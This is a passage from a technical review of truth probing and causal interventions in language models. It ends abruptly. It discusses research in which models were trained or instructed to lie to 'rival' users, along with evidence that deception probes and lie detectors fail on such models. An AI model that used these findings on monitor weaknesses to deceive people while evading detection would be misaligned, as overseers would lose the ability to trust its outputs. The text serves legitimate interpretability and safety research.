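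Adding negated sentences to a dataset is easy once someone notices they are missing. Herrmann and Levinstein think other properties will be much harder to separate from truth. Researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and these also tend to be easy to verify online, accepted by the scientific community and believed by most Westerners. A probe for "true and easy to verify online" would do as well on the usual datasets as a probe for truth. The labels also record what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) stress in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*.

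### One probe with two names

Jayabahu studied the problem in a game where two properties coincide on some trials and are opposites on others. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, for instance by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the other value. The model replies with a single letter, and the prompt specifies which letter stands for 0 and which for 1. Jayabahu changes the letters on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

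Some models had instructions to deceive rivals. Others learned to do so by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earns a reward. With an ally, a truthful answer earned 1 point and a false one lost 1. With a rival, a false answer earned 1.5 points and a truthful one lost 2.

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to detect the true bit, using only ally trials. On those trials, the true bit is also the answer that the game prescribes, so training a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same activations and labels and produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither the training data nor further ally trials can show whether the result is a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe.

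On rival trials, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit. Jayabahu scores the probes there by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random trial with label 1 above a random trial with label 0. Guessing scores 0.5. If $s_1$ is the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score where the true bit is 0, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0).$$

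Using the prescribed answer as the label instead swaps the two groups:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1).$$

For any model and any layer, the two AUROCs must add up to 1, because either $s_1$ is higher, $s_0$ is higher, or they tie. A truth probe that scores 0.006 on rival trials therefore scores 0.994 as a probe for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu claims that a probe score below chance can't establish that a model has learned to hide the truth or that it no longer represents the truth. This matters for interpreting results from two groups, which have reported deception probes with AUROCs of about 0.37 in some settings, worse than guessing. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused those results.

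The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. After reward training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial. Probes trained on ally trials scored an average of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, across three training runs. Jayabahu then trained probes on ally and rival trials together, still using the true bit as the label. These probes scored 1.000 on the same rival trials at the same layer, so the information was present there in a form that a linear probe could extract.

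Flipping the sign of the first probe would also have produced a good score on rival trials, 0.994, but the flipped probe would have been wrong about allies. The second probe differs from this flipped probe. At layer 32, its direction is about 57 degrees from the first probe's, whereas a flipped direction would be 180 degrees away. Probes trained on ally trials ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones. Jayabahu notes a similar pattern in earlier work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that probes in middle layers usually give the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes follow the model's output.

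The comparison is confounded because the second probe was trained on about 700 examples and the first on about 350. Jayabahu did not repeat the experiment with equal numbers, so although the score of 1.000 shows that the true bit is recoverable, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The method also needs labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model for undetected deception would not have.

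The argument also can't be used to predict which property a probe will follow when the two differ. Two of the reward-trained models ended up giving rivals the same value every time. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, so they mostly ranked by the true bit.

Even with the same model, the result can depend on how the researcher trains the probe. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions about rivals. A probe trained under one wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14. New probes, each trained on ally trials under a single wording, scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some wordings had reversed the model's encoding of the bit. Under one wording, the new and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080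 and the frozen one 0.986.

### A bit that the prompt gives away

Jayabahu acknowledges that the most serious limit on these results is that the prompt states the bit. A probe that finds the bit at the final layer may be finding a copy of a number given a few words earlier. Such a copy is information about truth only in a weak sense, and finding it would not show that the model had worked out or remembered that something is true.

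In a variant of the game, the model must infer the bit. The prompt might give the number of items in two queues and say that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. Jayabahu varies both the numbers and the direction of the rule, so neither determines the bit alone. With Gemma, probes trained on both kinds of trial performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, they could find it by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying and suggests the model needs those layers to compare the numbers.

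However, this version never produced a model that deceived reliably. Three attempts at reward training failed, and the variant's Gemma model, which was instructed to deceive, answered falsely on only about 55% of rival trials. The direction found with the stated bit also transferred badly, which shows that it tracked something narrower than truth. When Jayabahu froze it and applied it to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma, its score fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

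Jayabahu also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations and watching the output. In the reward-trained Gemma, steering along the direction from the mixed trials made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Steering had more effect on a Gemma model instructed to deceive. On rival trials where the true bit was 1, steering that model along the direction from mixed trials produced truthful answers between 37% and 52% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. With the direction from ally trials, the range was 16% to 93%.

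So the better predictor of truth had less influence on the answer. But each push was the same on every trial and may have only made the model favour one value of the bit. The experiment therefore can't show whether later layers use the information about truth.

### Correct answers and probable answers

Outside a specially built game, it's less obvious what a truth probe might be detecting instead of truth. Yu, Li and colleagues (*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) propose that probes for correctness mainly detect how much probability the model gives to an answer.

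A model can reach the same answer in many ways, as when several solutions to a maths problem all end in 12. Yu and colleagues call the set of all continuations that lead to one answer its basin, and the total probability of those continuations the basin's mass. For free-form questions, they estimate the mass by sampling many solutions and counting how often each answer comes up. For multiple-choice questions, they use the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

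A competent model usually gives the correct answer the most mass, so a probe for mass would look like a probe for correctness. Azaria and Mitchell found that a sentence's probability is a poor guide to its truth, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. That finding doesn't count against Yu and colleagues, because mass adds up the probabilities of every way of giving an answer and so depends much less on the wording of any one of them.

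They tested the idea by changing which questions a probe learned from. Each training example paired a correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, and the labels were always accurate. The correct answer had more mass than the wrong one in the aligned training set, and less in the conflicting set. They then used both probes to pick answers to the same new questions, and compared the probes with a baseline that picks the answer whose words have the highest average log probability.

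The comparison covered four models and three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety). In all twelve combinations, the probe trained on the aligned set beat the baseline and the probe trained on the conflicting set did worse than it. It is hard to see why the choice of training questions would have mattered so consistently if both probes had learned to detect correctness.

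The effect was weaker on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers sampled 128 worked solutions per question from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the aligned set, the correct answer came up 108 times on average and the paired wrong answer once. In the conflicting set, the averages were 26 and 102. Each probe then scored all 128 solutions to each of 188 new questions. The aligned probe's top-scoring solution was correct for 78.72% of the questions and the conflicting probe's for 70.74%, a difference of 15 questions. The conflicting probe's result is hard to interpret, because a random choice among the 128 solutions would also often be correct on questions that the model usually gets right.

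An experiment in which the probes never saw a correct answer is more telling. Yu and colleagues took 100 questions, kept only the most and least probable wrong answers to each, and trained a probe to identify the more probable of the two. On new ARC-Challenge questions with four options, this probe's top choice was the correct answer 78.03% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50.04% for the baseline. With Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 83.28% and the baseline 65.41%. The advantage was smaller on SafetyBench, where the Qwen model's probe scored 61.33% and the baseline 55.00%. A researcher who saw only the accuracy might easily have called these truth probes.

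These results could also mean that the model represents how likely each answer is to be true and gives more mass to the likelier ones. A probe trained on wrong answers could then have learned to detect this likelihood, and would rank correct answers highest. The conflicting training set doesn't rule this out, because a model that gives more mass to a wrong answer may mistakenly represent that answer as more likely to be true. The experiments separate mass from correctness, but separating mass from what the model represents as true would require cases where the model favours an answer that it represents as false.

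Jayabahu's game comes closer to that situation. On rival trials, the reward-trained Gemma gave more probability to the false answer, but the probe from the mixed trials still ranked the true bit perfectly. A linear combination of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role could not have produced this ranking, because the true bit depends on the pairing of the two, just as a statement can be true only if two numbers match. So activations can carry information about truth even when answer mass alone would favor the false answer, at least when the prompt contains the truth.

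Yu and colleagues also found that the effect of steering can reverse. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and wrong answers, then added the resulting vector to Gemma-3-4B's activations on new questions from BBQ and SafetyBench. With the same vector added, whichever answer already had more mass gained more, even when that answer was wrong.

A vector that stood for correctness should have helped correct answers in both. But the researchers had built this one from questions where the correct answer also had more mass, so it mixed the two properties. The reversal shows that this standard way of building a "correctness" vector can produce a vector that stands for something else. A better choice of questions might still isolate correctness, and the test covered only one model and two benchmarks.

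### What a high score licenses

A good score on held-out statements does show that a model's activations carry information about truth, for statements and contexts like those in the test. Harding's criterion is relative to a task, so truth probes pass it on many tasks. They pass equally for any other property with the same labels. If $Z$ is truth, $Z'$ is another property, and the two agree on every input in the task, then each probe has the same loss on both, and the usable information is the same as well:

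$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Z').$$

Collecting more inputs of the same kind doesn't help. A researcher has to name the alternative property and find inputs where it differs from truth. (Whether there is always a fact about which of the two a state represents is a further, philosophical question.)

When the two properties agree on most inputs, finding enough exceptions can take a large dataset. Jayabahu suggests having at least 25 disagreements before attempting a comparison, which takes about 500 trials if the labels agree on 95% of them and about 2,500 if they agree on 99%. Even 25 may be too few to give a clear result. Conditional probing, with the mass of each answer as the baseline, is another check.

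Truth probes have often done badly when tested in unfamiliar conditions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested Azaria and Mitchell's kind of classifier on altered versions of the statements and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. They ran eight existing probes on the 8,916 responses they collected. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. These researchers too call for training data in which truth is not correlated with other concepts.

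*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared models instructed to lie with 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believe. Cooney checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. On instructed lies, across 31 models, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities got much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. By Jayabahu's argument, drops like these show that a probe's score no longer tracks the truth. Testing whether the activations still carry information about the truth would require a new probe trained on examples from the 13 models.

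## Testing for use by intervention

A successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe found. Belinkov describes a 2021 experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on datasets where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property therefore couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

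Harding's use test therefore reduces the information that $h(s)$ carries about $Z$ and checks whether the model's output gets worse. The main difficulty with this intervention is avoiding changes to anything else, because a bad edit can make unused information look used, or the reverse.

### The ablate and control conditions

Harding defines the edit by its effect on every probe in $\mathcal{G}_{Z,S_{Dec}}$, the set of plausible proxies for the later layers. Let $a$ be a function that takes an activation and returns an altered one. It satisfies the ablate condition for $Z$ if, for every successful probe $g$ in that set,

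$$H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))).$$

An ablation is an edit that makes every plausible probe's prediction less certain. Suppose a probe gives "true" a probability of 0.95 for the activation of "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The entropy of that prediction is 0.29 bits. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.60 raises the entropy to 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, and counts as an ablation if the other probes respond in the same way. An edit that lowers the probability to 0.05 is not an ablation, because it flips the prediction to "false" but leaves the entropy at 0.29 bits.

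The control condition covers everything else. For every other property $Y$ and every successful probe $g_Y$ among its plausible proxies, the edit must satisfy

$$D_{KL}\left(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\right) \approx 0.$$

If a topic probe gives "geography" a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.88 after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.003 bits. A flip from 0.95 to 0.05 gives a divergence of 3.8 bits, even though it leaves the entropy unchanged.

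Harding illustrates the need for this condition with the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher removes information about which nouns are singular, BERT becomes indifferent between the two verbs, and the researcher concludes that BERT had been using that information. If the edit also scrambled the activation's encoding of the sentence's structure, BERT might instead have failed because it could no longer tell which noun was the subject.

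An edit that meets both conditions is an ablate intervention. Harding counts the information about $Z$ as used on an input $s$ if such an edit makes the output worse on the task's goodness measure.

No experiment can check every plausible probe or every other property. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample of the plausible ones. Training a probe takes little compute, so a researcher can control for any property in a rival explanation. Choosing the smallest edit that works helps avoid disturbing properties nobody thought of, and random edits of the same size show how much disturbance to expect from any edit that large. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can separate them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activation represents.

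### Ways of editing an activation

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which dates from 2020, removes a property one direction at a time. The researcher trains a linear probe. For a property with two labels, the probe's weights define a single direction, written here as a vector $w$ of length 1, and the researcher subtracts the component of every activation along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

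That probe now gives the same prediction for every input. Another probe may still detect the property along a different direction, so the researcher trains a new one on the altered activations, projects out its direction, and repeats until new probes can't detect the property.

INLP approximately satisfies the ablate condition, but only for linear probes. Harding notes that its inventors could still train a non-linear probe to recover the property afterwards. INLP is also stronger than necessary, since it makes linear probes as uncertain as possible, while the condition requires only that probes become less certain.

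Projecting out a property's direction does not ensure that the control condition holds. Suppose a two-dimensional activation is $h = (3, 1)$, with one property along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation's score for the second property is $(3 + 1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. Projecting out $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 1)$, whose score for the second property is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The edit has removed three quarters of a score that it was supposed to leave unchanged. This happens whenever the two directions are not perpendicular, and a space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions.

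*LEACE* (2023) replaces INLP's loop with a formula. The name is short for least-squares concept erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, in slightly different notation, as

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(h - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary around it. Reading from the right, the formula centres the activation, rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, picks out the part correlated with the property ($P$), undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. For a property with two labels, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space.

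If the researcher knows each input's label, a simpler version subtracts the part of the activation that the label predicts. Suppose half the statements are true, and some number in the activation averages 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones. The edit subtracts 1 from that number for every true statement and adds 1 for every false one, so both groups average 2.

After LEACE, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that gives the same output for every activation. Among affine edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least on average, which is roughly Harding's advice for protecting properties that nobody has listed. A later method, SPLINCE, also preserves the activations' covariance with the labels of the main task. But as with INLP, a non-linear probe may still decode the property after LEACE, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score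 can still be useful for ranking when the groups' averages are equal. For example, if false statements all score 0 and true ones score 1, 1 and −2, both groups average 0, yet a random true statement outranks a random false one two times out of three.

Patching replaces information instead of removing it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation at some point in the network. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the activation at the same point with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", that part of the network matters for recalling where landmarks are.

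In Harding's terms, patching approximates a modify intervention, which moves every plausible probe's prediction towards a chosen label. When the chosen label is the true one, this is a correct intervention, which she uses in her test for misrepresentation. Patching satisfies the control condition only if the two inputs match in every other respect, which is rarely possible outside simple templates. The researcher must also assume that the model encodes the second input correctly.

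A gradient edit starts from a trained probe and a target prediction $q$. The researcher calculates how a small change to each number in the activation would affect the probe's loss, takes a small step that lowers the loss, and repeats:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \nabla_h L(q, g(h)).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. Researchers usually choose a definite label as the target, so the edit approximates a modify intervention. Harding observes that a target of 50% for each label would produce an ablation instead. She also proposes adding a penalty to the loss whenever probes for other properties change their predictions, which would build the control condition into the edit.

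Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it is a poor ablation. Suppose a linear probe gives a true statement a probability of 0.95 and a false one 0.05. Steering that lowers the true statement's probability to 0.60 also lowers the false statement's to 0.004. Entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits for the true statement but falls from 0.29 to 0.04 bits for the false one. Steering can show that the later layers are sensitive to a direction, but it doesn't remove the information from the activations. A variant that *MidSteer* (2026) calls erasure mode does remove it. The paper proves that this variant is a special case of LEACE, for activations that have an average of zero and already vary equally in all directions.

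### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested how closely six of these methods come to doing what they are supposed to do in BERT. They used Wikipedia sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the methods were supposed to leave alone the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys").

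They trained separate validation probes to check each edit. Completeness measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the validation probe's prediction for the target property is to the intended one. An edit that flips the property should make the probe predict the opposite label, and an edit that removes it should make the probe give each label a probability of 50%. A removal that leaves the probe giving one label a probability of 0.95 scores 0.10, and one that leaves it at 0.60 scores 0.80. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other property changes. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity for probes is a different measure.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

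These were the scores in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, flips the property | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, flips the property | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, flips the property | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, flips the property | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
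| INLP | Linear, removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The two removal methods, which are closest to Harding's test, did worst. Their low completeness could easily lead to a false negative. If most of the information survives the edit, the later layers can keep using it, and the researcher may conclude that they never used it. BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time before any edits, and its accuracy generally fell more when the edit was more complete.

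Gradient edits, by contrast, usually changed the target property but did a lot of damage to the other one, which is how false positives arise. No method was reliable in every layer. Gradient edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was in the last three. Canby and colleagues suggest this may be because BERT encodes the property less linearly in its earlier layers.

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes each activation across their boundaries to the opposite side, so the large gap between the two methods' scores is surprising. Canby and colleagues attribute the gap to removal, which produces activations unlike any the model normally computes. An activation for "boy" that is changed from singular to plural has a natural counterpart in the activation for "boys", but one with number removed has no counterpart, because no English noun lacks number. The validation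 probes were not trained on such activations, so their predictions may not accurately reflect what information is left.

This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the low completeness scores partly reflect a problem with the measurement. It also creates a problem for the use test, because the later layers were not trained on such activations either, and their output might get worse simply because the input is unusual. Harding raises the same concern and adds that the effect can grow with each layer the altered activation passes through.

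Flipping avoids some of this trouble but tests something slightly different. With two options, a model that has lost the relevant information should be right about half the time, while a model with flipped information should nearly always be wrong. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy by almost 100 percentage points in most settings. This is good evidence that the final step of the computation responds to the edited directions, though selectivity was 0.72, so some of the effect could come from other properties.

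Canby and colleagues tested only one old model on one task and checked for damage to only one other property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same scores to Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its own method, HDMI, generally matched or beat AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on reliability across a range of grammatical tests. The comparison included no method that removes a property.

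### Information that can be decoded but is not used

The first well-known attempt to compare decoding with use was *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which removed linguistic properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. As a baseline, it also projected activations into random subspaces of the same dimension. It found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

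They used INLP to remove the properties, so all the doubts about INLP apply to this result. Belinkov also cites some contrary evidence from Lovering and colleagues in 2021, who used description length to measure how easy a property was to extract, and found that this correlated with whether a model's predictions were consistent with the property. Ease of extraction may therefore be a better guide than a probe's accuracy to whether a model uses a property.

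In real language it is hard to know which properties a model should be using. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* by training small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as "([{}])". Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket, which they call the top of the stack. They looked for the top of the stack, depth (the number of brackets open at a given point) and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the tree that describes the nesting).

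All three were decodable, though not equally well. The second of the models' two layers attended almost entirely to the bracket at the top of the stack, and a probe on the residual stream identified that bracket perfectly. In the base model, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values was 0.67 for depth and only 0.35 for distance.

Sharma and colleagues then intervened on the model and measured its accuracy on matching brackets at least ten positions apart, which was close to 100% before any edits. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect in the harder versions of the task. Removing the two directions most closely aligned with the distance probe also had no effect, although removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Removing the eight directions most closely aligned with the probe lowered accuracy by 1.5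 points, compared with 48.5 points for eight random directions. But accuracy fell by 97 points when they stopped the second layer from attending to the top of the stack, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random attention link.

They conclude that the models use only the top of the stack, which is a stronger claim than some of their other experiments support. They blocked attention in one case and removed directions in the other two, which are different kinds of edit. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention.

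The timing of an intervention also matters, because the depth and distance probes took their input from the end of the last layer, after attention had already found the matching bracket. Removing a direction there would be too late to disrupt the search. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the lists of numbers that a transformer compares to decide where to attend. Attention to the top of the stack then fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 is all of the attention, so the models probably do use some of this information to find the right bracket. Harding's test is whether anything later in the network depends on the information at a given point. The results show that information can be decodable at a point where nothing later depends on it, but not that the models never use it.

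### Backup routes

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the model had to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences. In three of four training runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to about chance. In the fourth, it did not, because some of the information about the subject was travelling through the first layer. Blocking this attention in both layers made that model fail. A researcher who tested only the fourth model and blocked attention only in its second layer might have concluded that attention to the subject was unimportant.

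Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that when researchers disable one component of a language model, later components that normally contribute little can compensate for it. The output then barely changes, and the test gives a false negative. Harding suggests checking the model's provisional prediction after each layer, using the model's final step to turn that layer's activation into token probabilities. An effect might be visible there before later layers compensate for it.

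### Patches that work through dormant directions

A researcher who suspects a property lies along one direction can patch only the component along that direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Geiger and colleagues, looks for such a direction by adjusting a candidate until patching along it changes the output as if the property had changed. Makelov and colleagues argue that this search can find directions the model does not normally use.

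They demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives. It computes three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, then outputs the third plus twice the second. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third alone supplies the $x$ that the network outputs.

Suppose we now patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The first hidden number differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the patch splits that difference between the first two numbers, adding 2 to each. The hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the third number, which normally determines the output, is still 1.

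Projection can mislead in the same way. Removing that direction from $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls from 1 to 0. Under a strict reading of Harding's ablate condition, this edit would fail, because a probe that uses the third number would give its answer with the same confidence as before. But the condition only helps if the researcher has included such a probe.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave something to" with the name "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. One search covered the activations inside layer 8's MLP, the small network that refines each list of numbers after attention. Earlier research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

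Makelov and colleagues found that patching along the resulting MLP direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. The reduction fell to 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. Patching the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar correction. They even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

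Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also classifies plainly genuine directions as illusions. In the tiny network, the third hidden number carries the signal, so patching its value from input 5 into the run on input 1 gives an output of 5. If a researcher first removes the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, the patch gives only 1.8, so this direction would also be an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' definition.

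Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure would count this as a reduction of about 50% in the model's preference, even though its choice would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the preference by half can matter even if it never changes the answer on its own.

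Wu and colleagues' example shows that losing most of an effect after the correction doesn't prove the effect was an illusion. However, the result with random weights is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful patch reveals something the MLP has learned. The two groups partly agree about GPT-2. Both found a strong effect in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the MLP normally provides the information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

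*Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Wu and others that DAS has substantial causal effects even in models with random initial weights. DAS searches for a direction that produces the effect the researcher is testing for, so a flexible enough search may create the structure it reports. *CausalGym*, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, includes control tasks to correct for this. After the correction, DAS was on average less selective than methods that do not search for a causal effect, including taking the difference between two groups' average activations.

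Instead of searching for a direction, Rozner and Shain briefly train a model on one altered example and see where else its behaviour changes. In one experiment, they taught RoBERTa-large to drop the "-er" from a single word, such as "taller", and measured whether the change spread more to words of the same kind (other comparatives) than to words of a different kind (nouns like "teacher"). On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained model scored 0.89 at separating the two kinds, and an untrained copy scored 0.52. The method does not identify which activations carry the distinction, so it can't replace the use test. But any intervention can also be tried on an untrained copy, and a direction that works equally well in both models is not evidence of something the model learned to use.

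## Do truth probes pass the use test?

In 2023, two groups changed language models' answers by steering activations along truth directions. Steering shows only that later layers are sensitive to a direction, which is less than Harding's use test requires. Three studies from 2026 have better controls, and one also removes parts of what a probe detects.

### The first interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, first looked for the activations in LLaMA-2 models that affect judgements of truth. One prompt contained two labelled statements about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one activation at a time, at each layer and token position, with the corresponding activation from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto, and recorded how far the model's prediction moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

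In the 13-billion-parameter model, patching had an effect at the city's name, where it presumably changed which city the later layers processed, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. It also had an effect at the statement's last word and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark guessed that the activations there hold the truth value of the whole statement.

They then steered those activations along directions found in different ways. Logistic regression, the usual method, fits weights that separate true from false statements. The mean difference is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In one version, both directions came from statements about cities and their negations, and Marks and Tegmark applied them to statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They added each direction to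 the activations for false statements and subtracted it from those for true ones. They scaled it so that adding it would change the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one.

To measure the effect on false statements, let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. Then

$$\text{effect} = \frac{PD_{\text{false, edited}} - PD_{\text{false}}}{PD_{\text{true}} - PD_{\text{false}}}.$$

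The effect is 0 if the edit leaves $PD$ unchanged, and 1 if it makes the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. If $PD$ is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the edit raises $PD$ for the false ones to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. When the edit is applied to true statements, the two groups swap places in the formula.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
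|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These are large effects, and they carry over from geography to vocabulary. But Marks and Tegmark derived the direction in the last row of the table from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one. As a probe for truth, this direction did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements are the improbable ones, yet it made the 13B model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the direction from cities did.

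Marks and Tegmark suspect this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Negated translations would have been a stronger test, because the correlation there is −0.89.

In the other early experiment, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models more truthful while they were generating text. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each layer's self-attention consists of several parallel units, called heads, and Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each head's output. The best probe could tell whether an answer was true with 83.3% accuracy. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs in the truthful direction at every token the model generated.

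The score is the share of answers that were true multiplied by the share that were informative. Steering raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. For the original LLaMA-7B, the score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with steering along a random direction, 34.8% along the probes' weights, and 42.3% along the mean difference.

The random direction's score shows that the gain did not come just from disturbing the model. However, a more cautious model would also do well on this benchmark, because "I have no comment" counts as a true answer. Stronger steering produced more such replies. In Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the reported scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

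When Alpaca instead had to rank ready-made answers, its accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. On three other question sets, the same directions improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The steering probably helped the model favour true answers, but much less than the doubled score suggests.

### An effect on the right word

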